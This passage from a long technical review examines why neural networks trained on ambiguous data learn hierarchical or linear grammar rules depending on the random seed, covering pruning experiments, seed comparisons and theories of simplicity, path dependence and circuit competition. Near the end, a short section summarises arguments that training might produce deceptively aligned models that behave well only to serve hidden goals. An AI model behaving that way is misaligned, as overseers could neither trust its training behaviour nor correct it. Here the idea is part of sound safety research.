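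The linear subnetwork persisted to the end of training. In the first third of training, pruning toward the linear rule occasionally gave a subnetwork with higher generalization accuracy, but after that both subnetworks remained easy to find. This is another difference from modular addition, where the network loses its memorized answers during cleanup.

The two agreement tasks gave similar results. For tense reinflection, rewarding wrong answers made the pruning unstable, so the researchers instead changed the verbs in 1% of the withheld examples to agree with the most recent noun and rewarded the network for producing those forms.

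If the published curves average all five seeds, the hierarchical subnetwork's steady 100% means every seed contained one, including seeds whose full network did not reach 100%. Hierarchical and linear runs would then share the same computations but differ in the balance between them. Pruning does not reveal what sets this balance. Qin and colleagues attribute the swings in their runs to competition between the rules, but they measured only behaviour. No one seems to have pruned a network just before and just after such a swing.

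### What the controls rule out

The 48 gates allow 2^48 possible subnetworks, about 280 trillion. Pruning toward the hierarchical rule uses examples for which only that rule gives the correct answer, so the procedure might build the rule from useful parts instead of finding it already formed in the network.

Ahuja and colleagues first applied all three kinds of pruning to networks with random weights, and all three failed. Selecting heads is therefore not enough to create either rule from random weights. But a random network has learned nothing about auxiliaries or questions, so this control can't show whether pruning could assemble a new rule from the parts of a trained network.

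In a second control, the researchers trained a network on the 100,000 ambiguous examples plus 10,000 that fit only the hierarchical rule. The full network generalized perfectly after a few thousand steps, and pruning it toward the linear rule never produced a subnetwork with 0% accuracy, even across 128 combinations of pruning settings. A trained network therefore does not contain every rule that someone might prune for. But if the pruning also used the added examples, it had to reward both correct and wrong answers to the same kind of question, and it might have failed for that reason alone.

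The reverse experiment, in which the added examples fit only the linear rule, avoids this problem. Pruning toward the hierarchical rule failed to reach 100%, even though this kind of pruning uses only examples from the generalization set. Together, the controls are good evidence that both subnetworks form because the training data are ambiguous.

The two subnetworks are weaker evidence that the full network contains two separate mechanisms, because they may share many heads. Closing most of the gates also puts the remaining heads in a situation that never occurred during training, where they may behave differently. A subnetwork that scores 100% shows that its heads are sufficient to choose the main auxiliary. To test whether the full network uses them, researchers could take a network that follows the hierarchical rule, switch off the heads that belong only to the hierarchical subnetwork,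 and check whether the network goes back to moving the first auxiliary.

### Networks with one head per layer

Networks with 4 or 16 heads per layer also contained both subnetworks. In networks with one head per layer, pruning toward either rule failed on average across five seeds. Yet the full one-head networks averaged about 70% generalization accuracy, compared with 60% for the four-head networks. Ahuja and colleagues do not explain this result.

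The method may be too coarse for these networks. They have only six gates, and closing one removes all the attention in a layer. If both rules depend on the same head, no choice of gates can separate them.

Averaging could also obscure a difference between seeds. If some one-head networks contained only the hierarchical rule and others only the linear rule, each kind of pruning would succeed in some seeds and fail in the rest, and both averages would look like failures. The seeds would then differ in which rules they contain, not just in the balance between them. The results for individual seeds would show whether this happened.

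### Comparing heads between seeds

Li and colleagues compared the attention heads of networks that had learned different rules. Among their 79 question-formation networks, those with a head whose attention reflected sentence structure on in-distribution sentences tended to follow the hierarchical rule on the withheld questions. But switching heads off did not change the networks' answers to those questions. The attention pattern therefore helps predict which rule a network follows, but it has not been shown to help the network apply that rule.

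Li and colleagues examined attention heads in their bracket task. In a properly nested string, read from left to right, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones. In "())(", they do so at the third bracket. They called a head hierarchical if its attention separated such positions from the others in at least 80% of the strings that contained both. Networks with heads that were hierarchical on in-distribution strings usually applied the nesting rule to the test strings.

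However, when the researchers switched these heads off, they found that some types suppressed the nesting rule, even though networks containing them were more likely to follow it. Removing a head also had only weakly correlated effects on in-distribution strings and the test strings. Experiments on familiar data can therefore be misleading about what a head does on unfamiliar data.

A mechanism may have no visible effect until the data change. Some single-layer bracket networks trained without weight decay classified the test strings by their first bracket alone. They can't have used this shortcut on in-distribution strings, because it misclassifies half of the invalid ones. Li and colleagues suspect that the shortcut is left over from early training and that the networks learned to suppress it only on familiar strings.

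Comparing networks trained from different seeds head by head is difficult because the same function can end up in different attention heads. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) examined Pythia, a family of open language models that includes copies trained from different seeds. Heads that attend to the previous word appeared at similar times in every copy, but their positions varied considerably. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) reports large differences in attention patterns between transformers trained on bracket strings with the same setup but different seeds.

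Different heads can also carry out the same procedure. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) describes a method that prunes a transformer and translates what remains into a short program in a language designed to mirror transformer operations. The researchers trained models from ten seeds on each of eight tasks. On four tasks, there were fewer distinct programs than distinct pruned networks, so some networks with different wiring were running the same program. Pruning itself adds variation, since repeated runs produced the same program every time for only 10 of 21 models.

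A difference in attention heads between a hierarchical seed and a linear seed is informative only if it is larger than the usual difference between two hierarchical seeds. Li and colleagues looked for one kind of attention pattern across many networks, but no one seems to have traced the complete circuits for the grammar tasks, meaning all the components that produce the answer and their connections, in hierarchical and linear seeds.

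Another approach avoids matching heads altogether. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, returned to the bracket task and compared the two rules by how precisely each one fixes the network's weights. They used the local learning coefficient, which is defined for very small ε as:

coefficient = −log₂(volume(ε/2) / volume(ε))

Here volume(ε) is the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the solution's loss. If the coefficient is 10, halving ε shrinks this volume by a factor of 2^10, or 1,024. A lower coefficient means more of the weights can change without harming performance.

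Wang and Murfet also estimated how each training string affects the coefficient of each solution. The strings whose effects on the two solutions differed most were recognizably almost nested or almost equal in number. Changing the training data accordingly shifted the share of networks that learned each rule. Their estimate measures how strongly an example favours one rule, and the competition account of the grammar results lacks such a measure. However, making the estimate requires networks that have already learned each solution.

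### Separate components in large language models

Large language models offer some evidence that structural and positional rules can depend on different parts of a network. In *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* (2025), Sankaranarayanan, Hadfield-Menell and Mueller tested six open models with 0.5 billion to 70 billion weights. They wrote nine hierarchical and nine linear grammars, split evenly among English, Italian and Japanese. The hierarchical grammars followed ordinary sentence structure, while a linear one might always make the negation the fifth word, as in "a woman reads a doesn't chapter".

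The models saw ten labelled examples and then judged whether a new sentence was grammatical. For each grammar, the researchers estimated how much each neuron (a single number in a layer's output) contributed to the correct judgement, and selected the top 1%. The selected neurons overlapped significantly more between two hierarchical grammars than between a hierarchical and a linear one.

They then replaced the activity of the selected neurons with its average value. Accuracy on hierarchical sentences fell more when they did this to the neurons for hierarchical grammars than to those for linear grammars, and the reverse was true for linear sentences. Replacing the activity of randomly chosen neurons had less effect. The separation was clear in four of the models but not in Llama 2 or the smallest Qwen model, and it was less consistent in Japanese.

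Ordinary sentences are also far more common in the models' training text than sentences with a misplaced "doesn't", so the neurons might simply respond to familiar language. To test this, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues replaced every English word with an invented one. The neurons for hierarchical English grammars still overlapped strongly with those for the invented hierarchical grammars, and disabling them still reduced accuracy. Familiarity explains at most a small part of the separation.

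The neuron sets don't show how many mechanisms are involved or what each one computes, and the results may depend on asking for grammaticality judgements. The linear grammars also differ from the linear rule in the question task, because almost no ordinary text follows a rule such as "put the negation fifth", while moving the first auxiliary gives the right answer on every question in the ambiguous training data.

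## Natural text, pretrained models and larger models

Natural text is less evenly balanced between the hierarchical and linear rules than text from an artificial grammar can be. It includes a few questions that fit only one of the rules, and networks can also learn shortcuts from it that depend on particular words. Networks trained on natural text still differ between seeds, but they rarely divide cleanly into those that follow the hierarchical rule and those that follow the linear one.

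### Speech to children

Yedetore, Linzen and colleagues (2023), in *How poor is the stimulus?*, trained LSTMs and transformers to predict the next word in about 8.5 million words of transcribed speech to children, less than the roughly 10 to 33 million words American children hear by the age of three. They trained each design ten times with different seeds. On 24 grammar tests, most runs scored above 90% on each phenomenon, but at least one run scored near the 50% expected from guessing.

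The researchers then gave the networks six candidate questions for statements such as "The dog who has seen a boy did try". Each candidate began with "has" or "did" and left out the first auxiliary, the main one or neither. The networks most often gave the highest probability to "Has the dog who has seen a boy try?", which starts with the first auxiliary but drops the main one. The correct question, "Did the dog who has seen a boy try?", was the second-rarest choice. Two of the six candidates depend only on sentence structure, so random choice would pick one of them 33% of the time. The LSTMs picked one 26% of the time and the transformers 27%.

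In a second experiment, the networks learned to turn statements into questions from 10,870 pairs taken from the same kind of speech. In every run, they got the first word of the question right for nearly all new pairs from this source. On artificial sentences whose subject contained a relative clause, they followed the linear rule more often than the hierarchical one. Training on next-word prediction first made the LSTMs slightly more hierarchical and the transformers less hierarchical.

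The choice also depended on which two auxiliaries were in the sentence. For some pairs, the transformers usually moved the first auxiliary. For others, they usually chose the same word wherever it stood, or began the question with an auxiliary that wasn't in the statement. For example, a network that always used "can" rather than "do" would start the question with "can" for both "the children who can play do learn" and "the children who do play can learn". It would score 50% on such sentences without using either rule.

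Yedetore and colleagues report averages over the ten runs, so we can't tell how many runs leaned toward each rule. But if most outputs follow word order for one pair of auxiliaries and favour a particular word for another, at least some individual networks must do both. Much of the mixture is therefore within networks, as in Frank and Mathis's 2007 simulation.

### Pretraining on large corpora

Much larger amounts of text can change the outcome. In *Coloring the Blank Slate*, Mueller, Frank and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned the English models T5 and BART and their multilingual versions, mT5 and mBART. All four are transformers that had already learned to restore damaged text. The tasks were forming questions and turning active sentences into passive ones, in English and German. The fine-tuning data contained 100,000 ambiguous examples for each task, about half of them sentences to copy. In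 the passive task, the hierarchical rule moves the object to the front, while the linear rule moves the second noun.

For comparison, the researchers trained small networks from scratch and averaged ten runs of each. The table shows how often the networks put the right auxiliary or noun at the front in the withheld sentences:

| Network | English questions | German questions | English passives | German passives |
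|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM from scratch | 11% | 33% | 5% | 44% |
| Transformer from scratch | 7% | 5% | 4% | 7% |
| T5 | 87% | not tested | 100% | not tested |
| BART | 96% | not tested | 100% | not tested |
| mT5 | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| mBART | 59% | 82% | 80% | 98% |

When the networks trained from scratch did not apply the hierarchical rule, they almost always applied the linear one. The same was true of networks with the pretrained models' architecture but random initial weights, which means pretraining rather than architecture made the difference. All these networks have a separate encoder and learned to produce only the output sentence. Ahuja and colleagues never got a perfect score on English questions with that combination, but pretraining was enough to overcome the disadvantage.

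These results don't show how the models would resolve a real ambiguity, because their pretraining text probably contained questions that fit only the hierarchical rule. Mueller and colleagues also used only one released copy of each pretrained model, so they could not test whether another pretraining seed would have led to a different rule. They don't report how much scores varied between fine-tuning runs, so mBART's 59% is hard to interpret.

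Mueller and Linzen (2023), in *How to Plant Trees in LMs*, looked for the features of pretraining that matter by fine-tuning versions of T5 that differed in one dimension at a time. Per added weight, extra layers raised accuracy on complete questions more than five times as much as wider word representations did. In-distribution accuracy was usually 100% from the first checkpoint onward, so it couldn't be used to choose between checkpoints. The researchers therefore averaged generalization accuracy over all checkpoints, which hides any swings during fine-tuning.

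Mueller and Linzen also pretrained their own models and found that speech to children produced a hierarchical preference with about a tenth of the data needed from Wikipedia or the web. This seems to conflict with the results of Yedetore and colleagues, who used the same collection of transcripts. One difference is that Mueller and Linzen pretrained their models to fill in missing stretches of text. Another is that their fine-tuning data included center-embedded statements to copy. Training on such statements made small language models more hierarchical in Qin and colleagues' experiments, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the networks that Mueller and colleagues trained from scratch also saw them and still followed the linear rule.

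### One hundred copies of BERT

The clearest evidence that seeds matter after pretraining comes from a different task, judging whether one sentence implies another. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned Google's language model BERT on this task 100 times. Every run started from the same pretrained weights, and only the order of the examples and the initial weights of a small classifier on top of BERT varied.

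All 100 runs scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary test examples, and any two runs gave the same label 93.1% of the time on average. The researchers then used sentence pairs designed so that a simple heuristic would give the wrong answer. The heuristic is to answer "yes" if every word of the second sentence also occurs in the first. It wrongly implies that if the doctor visited the lawyer, the lawyer visited the doctor.

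| What makes the heuristic fail | First sentence | Sentence that does not follow | Lowest run | Mean | Highest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | The doctor visited the lawyer. | The lawyer visited the doctor. | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Phrase attached to the subject | The tourist by the manager saw the artists. | The artists saw the manager. | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Relative clause | The actors saw the author who the judge advised. | The author saw the judge. | 9% | 33% | 67% |
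| Two nouns joined by "and" | The doctors saw the athlete and the judge. | The athlete saw the judge. | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| Passive | The student was stopped by the doctor. | The student stopped the doctor. | 0% | 1% | 4% |
| All five types | | | 5% | 28% | 55% |

Guessing would be right half the time, so even the best run was barely above chance over all five types. None of the 100 runs had reliably learned to use sentence structure here. The runs seem to have relied on word overlap to different degrees rather than splitting between two rules. If every run had scored either 0% or 100%, an average of 28% would imply a standard deviation of 45 points, but the actual figure was 12. Nearly all the runs failed completely on passives.

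McCoy and colleagues suspect that many solutions fit the training data equally well, so small differences in training could affect which one a model learns. They expected even more variation if BERT's pretraining were repeated with new seeds, because their own runs shared nearly all their initial weights.

In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) found two clusters among the same 100 models. They averaged the weights of two models in varying proportions and measured the loss of each blend. The loss stayed low when both models came from the same cluster and rose when they came from different ones. Models in the smaller cluster treated sentences largely as unordered sets of words. Those in the larger cluster were more sensitive to sentence structure but relied on other shortcuts, such as treating any clause inside a true sentence as true.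 On a separate task, recognizing paraphrases, longer fine-tuning moved some models near the boundary into the larger cluster, but models near the centre of either cluster stayed there. More training may therefore help only some of the runs that have learned a poor heuristic.

### How size changes the odds

A larger network can be more likely to learn a rule without being certain to. If a share p of runs succeeds, the average score is:

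mean = p × average of successful runs + (1 − p) × average of failed runs

The mean can therefore change because more runs succeed or because successful runs get better. Zhao and colleagues separated these two effects in experiments with hundreds of seeds. On addition, highly successful runs appeared suddenly once the networks had three layers, or two attention heads per layer. Networks of that size could learn the procedure, but most runs succeeded only when the networks were larger.

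Larger networks do not always succeed more often. On a task that required networks to count further than in training, widening the network first lowered the average score, then raised it again. Successful runs kept improving as width increased, but over part of the range fewer runs succeeded. As a hypothetical example, if failed runs score 0%, the success rate falls from 80% to 50%, and the average score of successful runs rises from 80% to 90%, the overall mean drops from 64% to 45%.

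For question formation, greater size made results vary more across seeds. The data that divided Zhao and colleagues' six-layer networks between the two rules left the three-layer networks clustered around 70%. When center-embedded statements made up only 10% of the copies, runs scored either 0% or between 80% and 100%. When they made up 90%, the loss on the withheld questions also formed separate groups, and a statistical test rejected a single peak.

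Training billion-weight models from scratch with 80 seeds would take a lot of computation, so Zhao and colleagues started with two pretrained Qwen2.5 models instead. They replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random weights, then continued training on news mixed with multiple-choice questions. When 10% of the data were multiple-choice questions, runs of the model with 0.5 billion weights fell into two groups. One group scored near 0% because it didn't answer in the required format, while the other scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options. When the share exceeded 20%, all 80 runs scored around 25% or higher.

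Every run of the model with 1.5 billion weights already reached that level at 10%, so the larger model needed less relevant data for its seeds to agree. Its runs still split into two groups when the share was much lower. This is only indirect evidence about grammar, because the groups mainly reflect whether a model learned an answer format and all runs shared most of their pretrained weights.

### How closely pretrained models agree on grammar

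Developers usually train a large language model only once, so comparisons of pretraining seeds are rare. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) made many of them possible by adding new training runs of Pythia, bringing the total to ten at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. The seed changes both the initial weights and how documents are shuffled and combined into training batches.

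*Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (Michaelov and Arnett, 2025) used these models to study the agreement problem behind tense reinflection. It compared the probabilities of the singular and plural verb after phrases such as "the athletes near the bike". At first, the models gave a higher probability to whichever form was more common in the training text. Within the first few hundred of 143,000 steps, they began to match the verb to the nearest noun, as the linear rule does. Later they increasingly matched it to the subject. Results varied somewhat between seeds, and the smaller models were less stable, but the overall sequence was similar.

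The sequence resembles structural grokking, except that following the linear rule increases the training loss on ordinary text but not on the ambiguous data. The loss increases because ordinary text contains sentences in which the nearest noun and the subject differ in number.

Similar accuracy does not mean that models give the same answers. On general multiple-choice tests, van der Wal and colleagues found nearly the same accuracy across most seeds, but only moderate agreement on individual questions. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches that would occur by chance:

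kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa settled at about 0.5. If chance agreement were 25%, a kappa of 0.5 would mean that two models gave the same answer 62.5% of the time. The models' internal information about parts of speech and grammatical relations developed consistently across seeds. Only two of the 50 runs had clearly unusual accuracy, both at the largest size and both with sudden spikes in training loss.

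Even when two models prefer the same sentence, they can differ in how strongly they prefer it. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two models give identical probabilities:

divergence = Σ p(option) × log(p(option) / q(option))

Here p and q are the probabilities assigned by models trained from two different seeds. If one model gives a grammatical sentence 90% and its ungrammatical partner 10%, while the other gives them 60% and 40%, both models correctly prefer the grammatical sentence, but the divergence is 0.23.

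With five seeds per model size, predictions first became more alike across seeds as the models learned how common each word is. Between steps 256 and 2,000, when the models began to use context, their predictions became less alike, even though every model was improving. After that, the larger models' predictions slowly became more alike again, while the smallest models' predictions ended about as different as they had been at the start. The pattern was similar on BLiMP, a large collection of paired grammatical and ungrammatical English sentences. Predictions were more alike across seeds for function words, including auxiliaries such as "can", than for nouns, main verbs and adjectives.

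In models with 3 billion weights, total grammar scores differ little between seeds. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three seeds of a standard model differed by 1.6 percentage points on BLiMP and by 0.5 points on a set of general tasks. The paper tested whether training on strings of brackets before ordinary text improves a model's grammar. The estimated effect on BLiMP ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points depending on the seed, so even these small differences could have led a researcher with only one seed to conclude either that the method helps or that it hurts.

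Seeds can agree almost completely on simple grammar. Deng and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026), in *From Parallels to Divergence*, translated English text into 96 artificial languages with different word orders and case endings, then trained three copies of GPT-2-small, a small, older language model, on each. The models chose the grammatical sentence 88.4% of the time on average across 34 phenomena. On the basic order of subject, verb and object, they averaged 100.0% across all languages and seeds, so practically every run must have learned the correct order. On harder phenomena, an average can't show how closely the seeds agreed.

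Models that agree closely on such tests can still generalize differently from new data. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* reports an experiment in which ten seeds of Pythia learned facts about invented people, cities and countries, then had to combine two facts they had learned separately. After the same fine-tuning, scores ranged from 0.21 to 0.32 for models with 160 million weights and from 0.30 to 0.54 for those with 410 million. The researchers then trained the weakest of the smaller models to imitate the internal states of a stronger seed. Its score rose to 0.403, compared with 0.256 for a control treatment, so differences in internal states caused at least part of the gap in scores.

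That task involves facts rather than grammar, but the same models could help show where the grammatical split comes from. Researchers could fine-tune each of the ten Pythia seeds several times on the ambiguous question data. If runs from the same pretraining seed followed the same rule while different pretraining seeds followed different ones, the split would come from pretraining. If all the runs followed the hierarchical rule, pretraining on ordinary text would have determined the rule before fine-tuning began.

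## Theories of which rule training selects

The experiments measure how often networks learn each rule under many conditions, but they don't explain why training favours one rule when both fit the data, or why the outcome can depend on the seed. Researchers have proposed three main explanations. The simplicity explanation is that training favours the rule that gives the shortest description of all the data. The path dependence explanation is that chance events early in training determine which rule the network learns. The competition explanation is that a network learns both rules, and the one that needs smaller weights to produce the same outputs gradually replaces the other.

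### The Bayesian comparison of grammars

Simplicity bias is the tendency of training to favour simple solutions over complicated ones that fit the data equally well. Ahuja and colleagues used Bayes' rule to test their idea that sentence structure is the simpler way to predict every word:

posterior probability of a grammar ∝ likelihood × prior

The likelihood is the probability that the grammar would generate the observed sentences, so it measures fit. The prior is the grammar's probability before any data, and in this comparison it is higher for shorter grammars. A grammar with a high posterior describes the data well with few rules.

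Each grammar is a set of rewriting rules with probabilities that generates sentence types, which are sequences of word categories. For example, "The walrus sings" has the type "determiner, singular noun, intransitive verb". The hierarchical grammar builds phrases out of smaller phrases, and each verb agrees with its subject. The linear grammar produces a sentence from left to right, one word at a time, and each verb agrees with the most recent noun. Each grammar generates 180 sentence types, and the 120 they share serve as the ambiguous training data.

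The hierarchical grammar can reuse its rules for a noun phrase wherever one occurs, while the linear grammar needs separate rules for different positions. The linear grammar therefore has 41 symbols (labels for phrases or intermediate steps) and 63 rules, while the hierarchical grammar has 25 symbols and 38 rules. Under the prior that Ahuja and colleagues chose, each added symbol halves a grammar's probability, so the 16 extra symbols make the linear grammar about 65,000 times less probable. Specifying its 25 extra rules reduces its probability by a far larger factor.

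The comparison also included two extreme grammars. One is a memorized list of the sentence types, and the other lets any category follow any other. The table gives natural logarithms, so numbers closer to zero are better:

| Grammar | Prior, 120 types | Fit, 120 types | Total, 120 types | Total, 12 types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | −367 | −639 | −1006 | −203 |
| Linear | −619 | −616 | −1235 | −220 |
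| Memorized list | −4567 | −574 | −5141 | −311 |
| Any order | −58 | −2297 | −2355 | −172 |

On 120 sentence types, the hierarchical grammar has the best combined score for prior and fit, 229 better than the linear grammar's. Its fit to the data is worse by 23, but its prior is better by 252. On a smaller set of 12 types without relative clauses, the crude any-order grammar scores best, because agreement rules worsen the prior by more than they improve the fit.

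The behaviour of transformers matched the best grammar for each data set. Those trained on 50,000 sentences of the 120 types nearly always made the main verb agree with its subject in withheld types. Those trained on 50,000 sentences of the 12 types scored about 50%, and changing their depth did not produce a preference for the hierarchical rule. The key comparisons between grammars gave the same results with 49 settings of the prior. However, the evidence that the networks' behaviour matches the best grammar comes from only two data sets.

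### Counting types or counting sentences

The result depends on counting each sentence type once. Ahuja and colleagues did this to model abstract structure without the influence of word frequencies, but a transformer's training loss sums over all 50,000 sentences, about 417 per type. If the likelihood also counted every sentence, the values in the fit column would grow 417-fold while the prior stayed the same. The linear grammar's advantage in fit would rise from 23 to about 9,600, far more than the hierarchical grammar's advantage of 252 from its prior. By the published figures, the linear grammar would overtake the hierarchical grammar at 11 sentences per type, and the memorized list would score better than both at 417.

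Counting types agrees with one result of Qin and colleagues, who found that networks commit to a general rule only when the copied statements have enough different structures. It is harder to reconcile with their finding that changing the share of center-embedded copies changed which rule most networks learned, since that change need not affect which types occur. A Bayesian account of the question task would probably have to give some weight to how often each type occurs, without letting the number of sentences outweigh the prior.

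### What the posterior would mean for seeds

If each run picks a grammar at random, with probability proportional to its posterior, the comparison predicts how often seeds will learn each rule. A log-posterior gap of 229 then means odds of e^229 to 1, or about 10^99 to 1, so no experiment would ever contain a run that learns the linear rule. If 75% of runs learn the hierarchical rule, the odds are only 3 to 1, which corresponds to a gap of ln 3, or about 1.1.

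| Gap in log posterior | Share of runs with the favoured rule |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1.1 | 75% |
| 2.2 | 90% |
| 4.6 | 99% |
| 229 | all but about one in 10^99 |

A visible split therefore requires totals in the hundreds or thousands to differ by less than about 5. If every run learned the grammar with the highest posterior, there would be no split.

This is consistent with the experiments, because the grammars describe simple agreement, on which language models generalize hierarchically. Ahuja and colleagues did not model question formation, where seeds disagree, because its sentence pairs need a more complex kind of grammar. The two rules could be almost tied on that task, but then a modest change in the data could move the gap by more than 5 and end the split. Zhao and colleagues still found split seeds whether 10%, 90% or 100% of the copies were center-embedded.

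Measuring simplicity in the weights leads to the same difficulty. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) reviews a Bayesian theory in which a simpler, less accurate solution can have a higher posterior than an accurate but more complex one. The theory measures complexity with the local learning coefficient, which Wang and Murfet used on the bracket task. For n training examples, the standard approximation is:

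−log posterior ≈ n × loss + coefficient × log n

With 100,000 examples, log n is 11.5. If two rules have the same loss, a difference of 0.1 between their coefficients gives odds of roughly 3 to 1, while a difference of 1 gives odds of 100,000 to 1. Here too, seeds would visibly disagree only if the rules were almost tied.

### The objection from delay and inconsistency

Qin and colleagues object that the simplicity account does not explain why networks learn the hierarchical rule after the linear one, or why runs differ. Its defenders could reply in several ways.

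Ahuja and colleagues say that they describe only what an ideal learner would choose, not how a transformer arrives at its answer. They acknowledge that the delay remains unexplained. Limiting the claim in this way protects the theory from the objection, but it also means that the theory predicts nothing about individual seeds.

Defenders can also argue that training takes time to find the simplest solution. Ahuja and colleagues mention a conjecture by Beren Millidge that training moves at random among solutions that fit the data perfectly until it reaches one that generalizes. If so, the runs that still follow the linear rule are just slow, and nearly all of them should switch eventually. Zhao and colleagues still saw the split after 600,000 steps, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

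A third reply is that "simple" means something different early in training. Qin and colleagues cite evidence that language models at first behave like models of short word sequences, which favor the linear rule. The hierarchical rule might become simpler only once the network predicts whole sentences well. Defenders would then need a measure of simplicity that favors the linear rule early in training and the hierarchical rule later. Without one, they could call whichever rule a network learned the simple one.

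Results on the bracket task suggest that such a measure may be hard to find. Li and colleagues found that weight decay, which should favour simple solutions, made two-layer transformers more likely to learn the nesting rule but pushed one- and three-layer transformers toward the counting rule. They concluded that which rule is simplest depends on the network's settings. Architecture also mattered, as every LSTM scored above 60% on the test of the nesting rule, while about a quarter of the transformers scored 0%.

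The evidence that training favours simpler solutions is better in ordinary grokking. *Grokking From Abstraction to Intelligence* (2026) reports that an estimate of a network's complexity fell sharply just as its accuracy on new examples jumped, in both a 48-layer and a 2-layer transformer. But in that setting the alternative to a general method is memorizing the answers, which is clearly more complex. Both grammatical rules are short, so we can't use the same tendency to predict which one training should favour.

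### Path dependence

*Path Dependence in ML Inductive Biases* (Hebbar and Hubinger, 2022) defines path dependence as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of its training. Suppose that a network can learn feature A or feature B first. A makes it easier to learn C, B makes it easier to learn D, and the network can't have both C and D. A chance event that speeds up the learning of A can then decide whether the network ends up with C or D. Path dependence is low if the network ends up with the same features whatever order it learns them in, or if a later component replaces C or D and erases the early difference.

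Hebbar and Hubinger list several properties that they suspect go together, though they say they have no proof. The question task has some of them but lacks others:

| Property | Results on the question task |
|---|---|
| Final models differ between seeds | yes, with many training sets |
| Models form distinct clusters | yes, among runs that settle |
| Small changes to training matter | yes, replacing 1% of the copies can be enough |
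| Each run stays in its cluster | not always, since some runs swing between the rules |
| Behaviour in mid-training predicts the outcome | not when the loss levels off, because every run is then at 0% |
| Early components survive | yes, a linear subnetwork persists to the end |

The biggest problem for the idea that early chance events determine the final rule is that the networks behave alike at the start of training. They may already differ internally, but no one has shown that such a difference predicts which rule a network learns.

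A tiny event late in training could also decide which rule a network learns. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, changing the order in which the computer added numbers could flip the outcome for individual seeds. If grammar networks are equally sensitive, accumulated rounding errors may be the best explanation for one seed's outcome, though researchers could still explain the odds of each outcome.

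Other tasks show much less path dependence. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) compared networks that had learned modular addition under eight optimizers and two specially constructed training procedures, with three seeds for each. All of them used the same kind of periodic computation. Hebbar and Hubinger expected the degree of path dependence to vary by task and architecture.

*Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) argues that grokking, or delayed generalization, depends mainly on whether the weight settings that work for the training examples also work for new ones, which depends on the data and architecture. In this account, the path through training, including the initial weights and the learning rate, is secondary and can't cause grokking on its own. If the same holds for grammar, ambiguous data would allow either rule, and the path would determine which one a model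 learns. That would fit the fast, perfect generalization that Ahuja and colleagues saw when they added unambiguous questions to the training data.

### The same question about goals

Path dependence also matters in arguments about what goals training gives an AI system. Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, considers a model that behaves well in training only because this serves another goal. Such a model could score as well in training as one with the intended goal, just as linear and hierarchical networks score equally well on ambiguous sentences.

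Hubinger analyses high and low path dependence separately, because researchers know too little about training to say which applies. If path dependence is low, one can compare the finished models directly and ask, for instance, which is simplest. If it is high, the order in which a model learns things matters, for example whether it acquires the intended goal before it understands how its training works. He concludes that training favours deception in both cases. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) draws a similar distinction and notes that arguments about the path may be irrelevant if training in effect compares types of model directly.

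According to Hebbar and Hubinger, high path dependence would make tests in the middle of training better guides to the final model and early interventions more likely to last. A disadvantage is that laboratories with slightly different procedures could end up with models that behave differently. The grammar networks have this disadvantage without the main advantage, because their outcomes vary but an early test of behaviour could not have predicted them. This combination is therefore possible, but results from tiny networks that learn grammar can't establish how likely it is for a model's goals.

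### Competition between circuits

*A Tale of Two Circuits* (Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla, 2023) examines the competition account at the level of circuits inside a network. The study trained a network of 1,000 neurons on 1,000 examples. Each input was 40 numbers, each +1 or −1, and the correct output was the product of three of them. The network had to learn which three.

Networks trained from five seeds first fitted the training examples while doing no better than chance on new ones. Then the weights of a few neurons grew rapidly, those of the others shrank, and accuracy on new examples rose sharply. After that, six neurons determined the output in three runs and eight in the other two. Four neurons would be enough for this task, but no run produced a four-neuron solution, which is evidence against a strict form of the simplicity account.

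Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, offer a reason why one circuit replaces another. Before a network outputs probabilities, it computes a score called a logit for each possible answer. A circuit is efficient if it produces large logits with small weights. Training with weight decay minimizes:

total loss = prediction loss + α × ½ × (size of the weights)²

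Here α sets the strength of weight decay. Larger logits raise the probability of correct answers and so lower the first term, while larger weights raise the second. Training therefore strengthens the more efficient circuit, the one that produces larger logits from weights of a given size. The network generalizes late if the general circuit is more efficient than the memorizing one but slower to learn. In a simulation, the delay disappeared when both circuits were learned at the same speed, and the network never generalized when the general circuit was less efficient.

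A memorizing circuit needs larger weights as the training set grows, while a general one does not, so at some critical size the two should be equally efficient. Varma and colleagues confirmed two predictions from this. Networks that had generalized went back to memorizing when trained further on a small enough subset of the data. Near the critical size, at least 6 of 200 runs ended with intermediate accuracy, and many others stayed at that level for a long time before generalizing fully. *The two clocks and the innovation window* describes a similar run that paused near 50% accuracy before it learned the parity rule.

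Efficiency also varied considerably between seeds. Varma and colleagues suspect that many circuits can carry out the same method and that the initial weights determine which one training finds. If so, seeds would matter most when two circuits are about equally efficient. The theory does not predict whether a network would then settle on one circuit or combine them.

### Why one circuit might stay in place

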